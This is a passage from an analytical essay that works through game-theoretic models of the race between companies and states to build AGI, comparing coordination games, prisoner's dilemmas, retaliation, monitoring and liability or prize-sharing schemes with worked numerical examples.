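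A player might also ask whether deploying is worthwhile at all. The leader expects to break even at the survival threshold:

V = (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π)

The survival threshold rises with D, and so does the survival threshold minus the pre-emption threshold. (Proposition 3 in the paper writes this difference as the pre-emption threshold minus the survival threshold.) Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. In this region, a player expects to lose by deploying but deploys anyway to avoid being the follower. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe does not deter the race and only widens this region.

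For example, let S = 0, π = 0.5, I = 1 and D = 100. The pre-emption threshold is 1/0.5 = 2, and the survival threshold is (1 + 50)/0.5 = 102. If V = 20, the players are well inside the suicide region. Deploying first is worth 10 − 50 − 1 = −41 and following is worth −50, so deploying first is better by 9.

But if neither player deploys, each gets about 0. Deploying is the best reply to a rival who is about to deploy, and waiting is the best reply to a rival who waits. That makes it a coordination game. Suppose that when both players rush to deploy, each has an even chance of being first. The kind of game then depends on V:

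| Value of AGI | Kind of game |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | Waiting is better whatever the rival does |
| 2 to 102 | Coordination game |
| 102 to 202 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 202 | Both players prefer a race to mutual waiting |

The suicide region is exactly the range in which the game is a coordination game. (The last boundary, 202, is also the value at which Tan's social planner would deploy. The planner counts the catastrophe twice, because it hits both players.)

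This changes the meaning of Tan's result about D. D cancels when a player chooses between leading and following, but it still affects the choice between leading and a world in which nobody deploys. With D = 10, deploying first at V = 20 is worth 10 − 5 − 1 = 4, which is better than waiting when the rival also waits, so the players face a prisoner's dilemma. Raising D to 100 makes it a coordination game.

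Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons has the same weakness. He finds that a larger D does discourage a nuclear first strike, and with these numbers his formula puts the nuclear threshold at 102, the same as the survival threshold for AGI. The two cases differ because he compares a first strike with peace, but compares deploying AGI with a rival deploying it. He relies on the usual point that AGI, unlike a nuclear strike, allows no retaliation. But at V = 20, the AGI rival would also lose 41 by going first, so it has a reason to wait even without a threat of retaliation.

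### How much suspicion restraint can survive

Tan acknowledges that mutual restraint is an equilibrium in other models. He cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, which finds that cooperation can be stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the first mover's advantage. He replies that their model describes the choice players have before a race begins. In his own model the race is already under way, and the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred".

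So his conclusion depends on a prediction about the rival, and his own payoffs show how confident a player would have to be in it. At V = 20 and D = 100, A can deploy at once and get −41. If it waits, it gets −50 if B deploys and 0 if B never does. A should therefore wait unless it thinks B is more than 82% likely to deploy. When S = 0, the limit inside the suicide region is

1 − (πV − I)/((1 − π)D).

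A's choice depends heavily on D. At D = 20, A would deploy if it thought B was more than 10% likely to deploy. At D = 1,000, the threshold rises to 98%.

This affects Tan's prediction about warning shots (limited disasters that reveal how dangerous AI is). He expects them to do little to slow the race, because they would only raise the players' estimates of D. His conclusion follows if each player is certain that the other will deploy. But if they are unsure, a higher D makes each player willing to hold back even when it thinks the other is more likely to deploy.

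Suspicion does more harm when a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If π stays at 0.5 for A's system but A thinks B's would be safe with probability only 0.4, following is worth −60 to A, and leading is better by 19 instead of 9. Tan calls the extra 10 the saviour premium. It equals D times the difference between the two probabilities, so a worse catastrophe makes leading more attractive relative to following. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of several AI companies, who justify moving fast by the danger of leaving AGI to someone less careful.

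Both players may believe they are the safer one, though at most one can be right. A still gets −41 by deploying and 0 if both wait, so the premium doesn't turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. It does mean that A will prefer to wait only if it thinks the other player is less than 68% likely to deploy, down from 82%.

Two papers give reasons to doubt that the rival is bound to deploy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, deny that a race to AGI was under way, noting that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and developers were releasing the weights of many frontier models. These signs concern governments more than companies, which were already competing hard. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts that people are going fast and say they are racing, but doubts that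 going fast clearly serves even their own selfish interests.

Even an all-out race to build AGI would not show that the winner will deploy a system it considers as likely as not to cause a catastrophe. Tan's remarks on monitoring support this distinction between building and deploying. If a leader could verify that its rival would be unable to deploy for a long time, he expects it to put safety first and wait until deployment was worthwhile in its own right. He also expects monitoring to become dangerous near the end of the race, when a player who sees that its rival is almost ready may rush out an unsafe system. On his account, players deploy inside the suicide region because of what they expect their rivals to do.

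### What the winner can expect to control

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the chance of losing control to separate the two games. Racing alone is worth πV − (1 − π)D if development costs nothing, while mutual restraint is worth 0. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of losing control is below V/(V + D), and a stag hunt when it is above. This is Tan's survival threshold rearranged, with I and S set to zero. The essayist and Tan agree about when racing alone stops being profitable, but differ in what they expect the rival to do.

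The boundary between a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game is at a 10% chance of losing control if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. Hunter Ash claimed that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", but the boundary is at 50% only if winning is as good as doom is bad.

The essay gives no estimate of its own for the chance of losing control, but cites Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who have both put it at 10% or more. It argues that an agreement is possible by the developers' own estimates. That conclusion depends on how much they value winning. A commenter objects that the benefit of winning could outweigh the harm of doom, since the winner might direct the resources of the whole reachable universe, and a leader might also hope to escape death from ageing. The developers' behaviour doesn't reveal which game they think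 they are in, because racing is the best reply to a racing rival in both a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game.

As the essayist notes, how bad it would be to lose the race does not affect the boundary between the two games, so fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But the worse losing would be, the more the players need to trust each other to hold back. In the earlier example, the follower lost nothing if the leader's AGI was safe. If the leader would then dominate the follower, and this would subtract 40 from the follower's payoff, following would be worth −70. A would then deploy if it thought B was more than 59% likely to deploy, whereas the threshold was 82% in the earlier example.

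Better control can also make cooperation harder. With V = 20, D = 100 and I = 1, raising π from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the expected payoff from deploying first from −41 to 7. Each player now does better by racing whatever the rival does, even though each expects −1.5 if both race and 0 if both wait. The game has changed from a coordination game to a prisoner's dilemma, though a much less dangerous one. When π is above about 0.91, both players prefer mutual racing to mutual waiting.

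Katzke and Futerman argue that a state is more likely to lose control of superintelligence if the technology gives its owner a decisive military advantage, though they take no position on how likely loss of control is overall. Such a system would have to overpower every other military, along with the AI systems just behind it. This suggests a very rapid leap in capability, which would leave little time to develop and test ways of controlling it. If superintelligence is decisive, the state that builds it first is therefore less likely to control it and gain the advantage.

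They add two dangers that could arise even if the system stays under human control. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack the project before it is finished. And if the project succeeds, the few people who command the system could overthrow their own government, so a democracy that raced to protect itself might lose its democratic government even if it won.

In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state will hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-ninth, or about 11%, chance that its rival will too. On these numbers, they are right that mutual restraint could hold even if verification were far from perfect.

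Another of their examples shows how much this depends on the chance of controlling superintelligence. The United States thinks that it has a 90% chance of control and that there is a 20% chance China will build superintelligence if the United States does not. It cares only about survival, and regards domination by China as no better than extinction. Building therefore carries a 10% risk of disaster and holding back a 20% risk, so it builds. Mutual restraint would still be best for it, but it would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. Katzke and Futerman's two examples require very different levels of trust, so an agreement that relied on weak verification would hold in one but not the other.

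Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give no probability of keeping control. They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe. One is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. The others are deliberate misuse, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI that does what individual people ask. These four remain possible even if AGI obeys its makers, so knowing how to align AI would not make winning the race safe.

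They start with a prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs as their argument proceeds:

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing brings large risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They intend only the order of the payoffs to matter. The second row is still a prisoner's dilemma, because they apply the risks only when both players race. The next two rows turn it into a coordination game by adding doubts about the winner's dominance and hopes for cooperation. They could have reached that result more directly by lowering the payoff from racing alone in the second row, since a single reckless project could also cause most of the catastrophes they consider. If that payoff fell below 3, the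 game would be a coordination game even if the winner could dominate everyone else.

They take no stand on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race whatever happens. They think no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes others more likely to join in. The last point goes beyond a strictly one-shot game, because it requires an earlier stage in which each side can still influence what the other will do.

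### Changing the game before anyone plays it

Before the decisive choice in a single-round race, the players can still try to change what they believe about each other, or they and their governments can change the payoffs.

A verified agreement changes beliefs. That can be enough in a coordination game, but in a prisoner's dilemma the agreement also needs penalties.

Which game the race resembles explains much of the disagreement about enforcement. Katzke and Futerman expect states to need little enforcement, since both would want to comply. They propose watching for large data centres and using outside auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think enforcement would need to be very strong and possibly respond to rather small breaches. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point.

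Inspections can also reveal military secrets, which is one reason arms-control treaties are rare. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable because a superintelligence project would look different from most civilian AI development. That distinction is doubtful when companies build frontier models to sell to the public. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that monitoring would also become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

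Writing for the Lowy Institute, Tan argues that the world cannot rely on trust and has to restructure the game by changing its payoffs. One of his proposals is a private liability that only the leader pays, so that it doesn't cancel out. A developer would place money in escrow or in a catastrophe bond before deploying, and forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. The payment has to come before any disaster because nobody would be left to collect it after an existential one.

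If the leader pays the liability only when its system is unsafe, as Tan's equation assumes, the amount that makes players wait until deployment benefits both of them together is 2D, or 200 in the example. He admits that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks the scheme would work best for disasters that people could survive. Smaller sums would still help. At V = 20, a liability of 18 reduces the leader's payoff to −50, the same as the follower's, so the reason to pre-empt disappears. (If the developer lost the deposit for any uncertified deployment, as his text describes, 9 would be enough.)

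The deposit scheme needs a regulator that can make every serious competitor pay a deposit, inspectors who can recognise a safe system, and a custodian the leader cannot overpower. A company might accept these conditions, but no regulator has authority over the United States and China. A competitor might also decide that dominating the world was worth losing its deposit.

Tan therefore also proposes sharing the prize, so that being first matters less. In the example at V = 20, the leader and follower expect the same payoff, −45.5, if the follower receives 45% of a safe AGI's value. The share would have to be 49.5% to meet the liability's goal of making players wait until deployment benefits both. Tan's scheme takes money from the winner, unlike Naudé and Dimitri's second prize, which adds money to the race and so raises investment.

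Either measure can remove the racing equilibrium from a coordination game, making waiting the better choice even for a player who distrusts its rival. But the winner might refuse to share the prize, just as it might refuse to pay under the windfall clause. To make the promise to share credible, the treaty would have to keep enough power or money outside the winner's control.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, June 2026) builds on Tan's model and tries to avoid the need for a coercive regulator. It proposes an independent matchmaker that arranges deals in which AI companies share computing power, data or discoveries. Each deal makes both companies' AI more valuable but also brings deployment closer, leaving less time for safety research. The matchmaker charges a fee equal to the expected harm from this lost time and spends the money on alignment research.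 In the model, this research makes AI safer, which lowers the survival threshold until it meets the pre-emption threshold and the suicide region closes.

Companies join only if the fee is less than both their gain from the deal and the cost of arranging it themselves. Suppose ten years of safety research have brought π to 0.5, the value of AGI is growing by 50% a year, and each company's AGI is worth 20. By Kapelko's formulas, a deal that raised the combined value by 10% would be worth 4 to the two companies together, and the fee would be about 1.4 if D = 100. But if D = 1,000, it would be about 14 and nobody would join. More productive deals wouldn't help, because the fee rises in proportion to the gain. A voluntary scheme with an honest fee therefore fails when the potential catastrophe is large enough compared with the value of AGI.

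The suicide region also never closes if the winner takes everything, because it closes only when (1 − π)D is no larger than IS/(1 − 2S), which is zero when S = 0. Even if the follower gets 10% of the value (S = 0.1), π would have to reach about 99.9% to close the region when D = 100 and I = 1. The matchmaker would have to finance a very large improvement in safety unless someone else shared the prize first.

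Alignment research can make AI more capable as well as safer, which could defeat the scheme. Kapelko shows that if too much of the funded work speeds up the race, arranging more deals cannot offset the harm. In a stricter version of the model, if any of the funded work speeds up the race, arranging more deals eventually becomes counterproductive. The matchmaker would therefore have to measure how much each project adds to capabilities and refuse to fund those that add too much, but Kapelko acknowledges that researchers still disagree about how to classify some of this work.

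The scheme excludes companies from future deals if they meet through the matchmaker and then deal directly. This deters them if the future deals are worth more than the fee they would save. Government projects could ignore the scheme, though Kapelko thinks the loss would be small because the United States and China are unlikely to share AI research anyway. For companies, the threat of exclusion depends on wanting another deal, so it weakens as one of them gets close to deploying AGI.

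## Many rounds before one finish: when the threat of retaliation can restrain a race

The threat of retaliation may restrain developers early in the race even if it stops working near the finish. AGI might arrive only once, but before then companies and governments make years of decisions about chips, staff, safety tests and releases, many of which their rivals can see. In a report for RAND, Abraham and colleagues model such a race between two countries, and their model can be used to calculate how close to the finish the threat stops working.

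### A single round

In the simplest version, each of two countries chooses once whether to hold back, developing AGI at its normal pace, or to race, moving resources away from reducing risks. One of them is certain to build AGI whatever they choose. The first to build it gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the country that holds back is first with probability x, which is less than 0.5. If either races, both lose c when AGI arrives, where c represents dangers such as loss of control, new weapons and war.

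Racing against a rival that holds back raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it brings the cost c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game if c is larger. A country whose rival races will pay c whatever it does, so it does better to race too.

Suppose A = 100, B = 0, x = 0.3 and c = 10. Racing alone gains 0.2 × 100 = 20 and costs 10, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives one country's expected payoffs.

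| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 50 | 20 |
| **Race** | 60 | 40 |

### Adding rounds

Now suppose that in each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, in which case the countries play another round. When it does arrive, their payoffs depend on what they are doing in that round. For now, we assume they earn nothing in the rounds before it arrives.

If each country has to pick one policy and keep to it, the extra rounds don't change the payoffs. AGI eventually arrives, and a country facing a restrained rival still gets 60 by racing and 50 by holding back. A race can therefore last for decades and still be a one-shot game if neither country can respond to what the other does.

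Retaliation changes the result. Suppose both countries hold back until one of them races, and then both race for good. A country that breaks ranks gets 60 if AGI arrives in that same round, before its rival can respond, and 40 if it arrives later. Restraint is better when

50 > 60(1 − p) + 40p,

which simplifies to 20(1 − p) < 10. AGI must be less than 50% likely to arrive in any one round. The general condition is

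(1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

This is the one-round condition for a coordination game, except that the gain from racing alone now counts only if AGI arrives before the rival responds. The 50% limit equals the basic threshold for cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, (60 − 50)/(60 − 40), even though the countries here collect their payoffs only once.

If the prize is ten times as large, so that A − B = 1,000, the condition becomes 200(1 − p) < 10, and the chance of AGI arriving in a round must be below 5%. Restraint is therefore still possible when players believe in a huge first-mover advantage, but only if the finish is much further away or the response is much faster.

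The threat works only because racing is dangerous. If c were zero, two racing countries would get 50 each, the same as two restrained ones, so neither would fear retaliation. But the danger also harms the country that retaliates. After a breach, both countries would gain by forgiving it and returning to restraint, and a country that expects forgiveness has less reason to show restraint in the first place.

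Abraham and colleagues note that two racing countries may be more dangerous than one, but their model uses the same cost, c, in both cases. If the cost were 10 with one racer and 20 with two, mutual racing would be worth only 30. The threat of retaliation would then be a stronger deterrent, and restraint would hold as long as AGI was less than 67% likely to arrive in a round. But if the cost with two racers rose above 30, a country whose rival started racing would do better to keep holding back than to retaliate, so the rival could ignore the threat.

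### What countries earn along the way

AI earns money before anyone builds AGI. In each round without AGI, let each country earn C if both hold back, D if both race, and F if it races alone. The expected number of such rounds is p/(1 − p).

With fixed policies, restraint is now an equilibrium when

((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) × (1 − p)/p < C − F.

In the example, if holding back earned 2 more per round than racing alone, restraint would hold without any threat of retaliation as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given round was below one-sixth. This would require a careful developer to earn more than a faster one, perhaps because customers value reliability.

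With retaliation, the condition is

c + (C − D) × p/(1 − p) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

If C is larger than D, mutual racing reduces what both countries earn, and the loss grows with the length of the race. Restraint therefore holds whenever AGI is unlikely enough to arrive in any one round. In the example, where C = 4, D = 3 and F = 6, the limit on that chance is 48% per round.

If C and D swap values, so that mutual racing earns 4 and mutual restraint 3, restraint holds only when the chance of AGI arriving in a round is between 17% and 33%. Above 33%, a country that starts racing is too likely to finish before its rival responds. Below 17%, the finish is so distant that the extra earnings from racing outweigh the danger at the end.

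Abraham and colleagues emphasise the first case, but the second may be closer to the AI industry, since customers pay for better models. Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also assume that two firms earn more when they advance equally.

### How long is a round?

Abraham and colleagues don't say how long a round lasts. Since retaliation begins in the following round, a round most naturally means the time a country needs to notice that its rival is racing and respond. That could be shorter or longer than a year, a budget cycle or the time between model releases.

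If AGI has the same chance q of arriving each year, the chance that it arrives within L years is 1 − (1 − q)^L. If no one earns anything before it arrives, this formula gives the longest response time that still deters racing in the two examples.

| Chance of AGI in a year | Longest response time if A − B = 100 | Longest response time if A − B = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.1 years | 84 days |
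| 50% | 1 year | 27 days |
| 90% | 3.6 months | 8 days |

So the same race can be a repeated game in one year and effectively one-shot a few years later, even if the prize stays the same size. A government that needs six months to confirm a breach and agree on a response could deter racing in most of the cases in the middle column but in none of those in the last column. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China would need ways to share information and verify each other's commitments, because a country can't punish racing that it hasn't detected.

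### The case against treating the race as repeated

Retaliation is a strong deterrent in this model because it wipes out the gain from racing. Once both countries are racing, each has an even chance of being first, even if one started earlier. In practice, a country that has spent a year training better models and building data centres still has them when its rival responds.

Even a modest head start, if it lasts, can make the threat of retaliation ineffective. Suppose it gives the country that broke ranks a 55% chance of being first after its rival joins in. That country then gets 45 in later rounds instead of 40, and restraint holds only if the chance of AGI arriving in a round is below 33%. If the head start gives it a 60% chance, it gets 50, as much as under mutual restraint, and retaliation can't deter it however distant the finish is.

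Racing may also make AGI arrive sooner, whereas Abraham and colleagues keep p fixed whatever the countries do. Suppose AGI is 30% likely to arrive in a round when both countries hold back and 60% likely when one races. A country that races while the other holds back then expects 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52, more than the 50 it gets from restraint. Whether the threat of retaliation can deter racing therefore depends on the chance of AGI arriving while somebody is racing, which may be much higher than the chance everyone observes while the agreement holds.

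Even if nobody races, AGI may get closer as knowledge accumulates, which Abraham and colleagues list among the limitations of their model. If both countries know that after some date the chance of AGI arriving in a round will stay above 50%, both will race from then on, whatever has happened before, and by backward induction they will race from the first round. Real governments don't know the date, but a shared belief that AGI will be very near by a certain year could weaken an agreement long before then.

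The final objection is that nobody can punish a country after it has won. The model already includes this, since a country that defects and builds AGI in the same round keeps its 60. The objection is decisive only if a country is likely to finish before anyone responds to its first defection. It also assumes that the loser gives up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* makes the same assumption, but lists a race in which the losing state goes on to build its own superintelligence as a possible extension. Whether the loser could then retaliate depends on whether the winner can stop it.

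### Races in which the lead persists

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, criticise both static and standard repeated-game models of the race. Static models can't show whether the threat of mutual defection could enforce an agreement, or how the players' incentives change over time. Standard repeated games can address these questions, but they leave out the stocks of arms or knowledge that players carry from one period to the next. This second criticism also applies to Abraham and colleagues' model, which appeared three years later.

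Fudenberg and Koh's model allows leads to persist. Two firms continuously choose how fast to improve their AI, from a pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a slower, constant rate. There is no risk as long as the leading firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can end both firms' profits at any moment. Firms can pause development and resume it later, and they keep the capability they have built.

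In the simplest case, the risk of disaster is constant once AI gets ahead of safety. If profits grow at a rate of 1 when both firms advance at full speed, and safety research advances at half that speed, then profits grow at 0.5 when both firms keep pace with safety. Racing therefore adds 0.5 to the growth rate, so both firms prefer restraint if the rate of disaster is above 0.5.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that, at moderate levels of risk, two firms that start even can sustain permanent restraint by threatening to race if and only if both prefer restraint to mutual racing. Each firm sees a breach at once and responds before its rival gets ahead, so leads don't undermine this result. A late response would give the rival time to build a lead, making restraint harder to sustain.

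Below that level of risk, the firms cannot sustain restraint because racing is too safe. Faster safety research helps because it reduces the growth that firms give up by holding back. If safety advanced at 0.8 of full speed, a disaster rate of 0.2 would be enough to sustain restraint. A firm that starts ahead may pause to let its rival catch up, but if safety research starts too far behind, the firm never stops racing.

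However, the race in this model has no finish. The firms compete until a disaster happens, so neither can win and escape retaliation. The model handles the objection about leads by assuming a fast response, but it leaves out the objection that a winner can't be punished.

### Paying a rival in knowledge

In Stafford and Trager's own model, leads persist and the race has a single finish. Two states accumulate AI discoveries, and one starts ahead. In each period, they decide whether to fund research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both. Any discovery may produce transformative AI, Stafford and Trager's term for a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then receives a benefit in every later period, and the loser suffers a loss.

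They examine a deal in which the state that is behind stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one of its older ones, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both return to the outcome they would reach without one, which is usually a race. The leader gets a guaranteed victory, the follower gets free technology, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one is testing new systems.

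In one example, research produces a discovery in 40% of periods and each discovery has a 10% chance of ending the race, so the leader needs 25 periods on average to finish alone. The deal works only if the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. A follower one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of overtaking. If the follower is three or more behind, the leader has too little to fear from a race and stops sharing.

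Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It occurs when AI that falls short of the breakthrough is still valuable enough that a follower will keep doing research no matter how far behind it is. When such AI is worth less, a large gap can end the race, because a follower with little hope of winning drops out or accepts the deal.

Higher stakes can help here, whereas in Abraham and colleagues' model a bigger prize always makes restraint harder. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 per period to 1, the follower accepts the deal at any distance, but the leader always refuses because it no longer fears losing enough to give away its discoveries.

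Whether the leader gives the follower money or knowledge also affects whether the deal holds. If the leader paid in money, it would pull further ahead each year, and in some cases it would eventually have no reason to keep paying. A follower that foresaw this would start racing before it lost its chance, so the deal could collapse at the outset. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the follower close enough to remain a threat. According to *The IAEA Solution*, such deals don't require either side to monitor the other perfectly.

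The bargain has a serious drawback for the follower, which gives up a chance of winning in return for technology and then suffers the full harm of losing when the leader succeeds. It also leaves the leader free to work at full speed. The bargain could reduce accidents and the pressure to cut corners, but it isn't a plan for delaying AGI until someone knows how to control it.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that it should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it. Many of those states refused to accept permanent inferiority without getting something in return, and the final 1968 version promised them help with civilian nuclear energy. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them.

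The example supports the idea that states will trade restraint for technology, but it is weaker evidence about a race to be first, because nuclear weapons already existed and no signatory was letting a rival build the first one. Alliances also protected many states that might otherwise have built their own. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons.

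### Short races and long ones

Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts find in *To regulate or not* that the length of a race can change which policies make sense. In their model, developers need W rounds of safe work to win a prize B, and they also share a smaller benefit b in every round. Unsafe developers avoid the cost of precautions and work s times as fast, but with some probability they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. In a simulated population of 100 developers, some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their rival's previous move. Developers tend to imitate those who earn more.

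In a short race, the final prize is worth more than everything developers earn along the way. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, safe development spreads only when the probability of a setback is above 78%. Developers as a group, however, would earn more by being safe whenever that probability is above 33%. Han and colleagues see a need for regulation when it is between 33% and 78%.

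The developers that copy their rivals don't improve this result. They play safe in the first round against an unsafe rival, fall behind, and stay behind when they start cutting corners too, so the unsafe rival still wins the whole prize. This is the clearest case of the objection about persistent leads, because one round's advantage decides the race and retaliation comes too late to change who wins.

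In a long race, the benefits of each round matter more than the prize for winning, and retaliation can reduce those benefits. Copying a rival holds off unsafe developers better than always being safe if unsafe work is rarely detected, but worse if it is detected often. If it is detected half the time, with a benefit of 4 and a safety cost of 1 per round, safe development spreads at any level of risk, even though developers would earn more if they were all unsafe when the risk is below 33%. Han and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging risk-taking in some long races.

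That advice doesn't carry over easily to AGI. The model measures welfare by what the developers earn, so it leaves out harm to everyone else. It also divides each developer's payoff by the number of rounds, which makes the same prize worth 1.5 times as much if it arrives 1.5 times as fast. If the model counted the total prize in a short race instead, the developers would earn more by all being safe, whatever the level of risk, and the 33% threshold would disappear.

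Stafford and Trager object that Han and colleagues replace strategic choice with a process of natural selection. Imitation makes sense when developers can watch many races and copy the winners, but in a race that happens only once, they have nobody to copy. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adapts the model so that players can't predict the last round. The game lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one.

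### When repetition makes things worse

In Root's model, repetition intensifies the rivalry between the United States and China. Pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" from breakthroughs on the way to AGI also make the rivalry less stable. The effect of repetition doesn't contradict Abraham and colleagues, who show that restraint can be an equilibrium, not that countries will reach it. The two models also give countries different options. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the worst a country can do to its rival is race, whereas countries in Root's model can sabotage each other, so more rounds may bring more opportunities to attack as well as to retaliate.

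Root finds that conditions for cooperation could emerge once existential and systemic risks accumulate. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, this resembles a cost c that rises as the race goes on. In the example with A − B = 100, the game becomes a coordination game once c passes 20, and both countries can then hold back even in the round when AGI is certain to arrive. That would also block backward induction from a known date, because both countries could plan to hold back in the last round if neither had raced earlier, and to race if either had.

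## What happens when a rival's stop is seen late or not trusted

Restraint that depends on a rival's response works only if the rival learns what has happened. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh work out how quickly the rival must learn this, and how much the two firms must trust each other, for a race to stop before it ends in disaster.

Both firms improve their AI at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, and there is no prize for finishing. While the more advanced firm is still improving its AI, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk grows as the technology advances. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

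### When each firm sees the other stop at once

Once a firm's rival has stopped, going a little further raises all the firm's future profits by some percentage, but it also puts all of them at risk, at a rate called the hazard. The firm should continue until the hazard is as large as the percentage gain.

In one example, each firm earns a share of a prize that grows with its own technology at a rate β = 0.3. If its technology is at x and its rival's at y, its share is e^(γx)/(e^(γx) + e^(γy)), where γ = 1 measures how strongly a lead attracts customers. The firm's rate of gain is β plus γ times the rival's share. When the firms are level, this is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4, so at time t it is 0.2 × e^(0.4t). It reaches 0.8 at t = 2.5 × ln 4, or about 3.5, which is the ceiling that neither firm goes past.

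To see why, suppose both firms are still racing at the ceiling. If A stops, B sees that it now faces a rival that will never move again. B's gain from continuing is then no higher than the hazard, so B stops too. A therefore knows that by stopping it can end the race with the two firms level. If A continues, its best possible outcome is that B stands still while A pulls ahead, and at the ceiling even that is worth less than stopping. The same reasoning applies to B. Neither firm has to threaten the other, but each has to know that the other will see it stop.

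The race will also run to at least about t = 1.9. The last firm to stop gains least from going further when its rival never left the starting line, because it is then in effect a monopolist. Its rate of gain in that case is 0.3 + 1/(e^t + 1), which equals the hazard at that point. A firm with a closer rival has more customers to win, so it goes at least as far. The two firms won't stop together any earlier, because each would do better to wait a moment, see the other stop and carry on alone.

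If the firms could commit to a common stopping date, they would choose an even earlier one. When both advance together, neither takes customers from the other, so the rate of gain is only 0.3. The hazard reaches that level at about t = 1.0.

| Stopping point | Time | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best common date for the two firms | 1.0 | 22% |
| Floor | 1.9 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.5 | 78% |

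Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which one firm has the role of stopping first, and with these numbers both firms stop at the ceiling. If each firm can see instantly when the other stops, the race is guaranteed to end, but here a disaster will probably end it before the firms do. The firms also count only their own lost profits, so a stopping date that suits both could still be far too late for everyone else.

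### When the news is slow

Suppose news of a stop arrives after a random delay. Until it arrives, the firm that stopped loses customers to a rival that is still advancing, and the danger continues.

In a second example, the hazard is constant at 1, so as long as anyone is racing, a disaster happens after one unit of time on average. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate of 0.25, and both firms discount the future at a rate of 0.1. The hazard is above 0.5 from the start, so the ceiling is zero. If the firms could see each other, both would stop immediately.

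If no news ever arrives, their payoffs, in multiples of current profit, are as follows.

| | B stops now | B never stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops now** | 10, 10 | 0.74, 1.67 |
| **A never stops** | 1.67, 0.74 | 1.18, 1.18 |

This is a coordination game. Neither firm sees the other's move in time to respond, so even a long race works like a single round, as it does in Abraham and colleagues' model when countries keep to fixed policies.

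News makes it more attractive to stop first, since the rival will stop too when it finds out. Let a be the rate of gain from a firm's own progress, b the rate of loss from its rival's, h the hazard and r the discount rate. Racing until disaster is an equilibrium if the average delay is at least

(h − a + b)/(ra),

which is 0.75/0.05 = 15 units in the example. Stopping together is an equilibrium as well, so slow news makes ruin possible but not inevitable.

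With a delay at the limit of fifteen units, a firm that stopped first would have only a 1 in 16 chance of its rival finding out before disaster struck. It would be willing to take that chance because a safe stop is worth 10 and a race only 1.18. If the firms discounted the future at a rate of 1 instead of 0.1, the limit would fall to 1.5 units. A more dangerous technology raises the limit because racing is then worth less.

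With any shorter delay, both firms in this example eventually stop in every equilibrium, unless disaster strikes first. They may not stop promptly, because each would rather stop second and gain ground until it learns that its rival has stopped. Economists call this a war of attrition. When news travels faster, a firm gains less by holding out, but each moment that both continue does as much harm as before, so they stop sooner.

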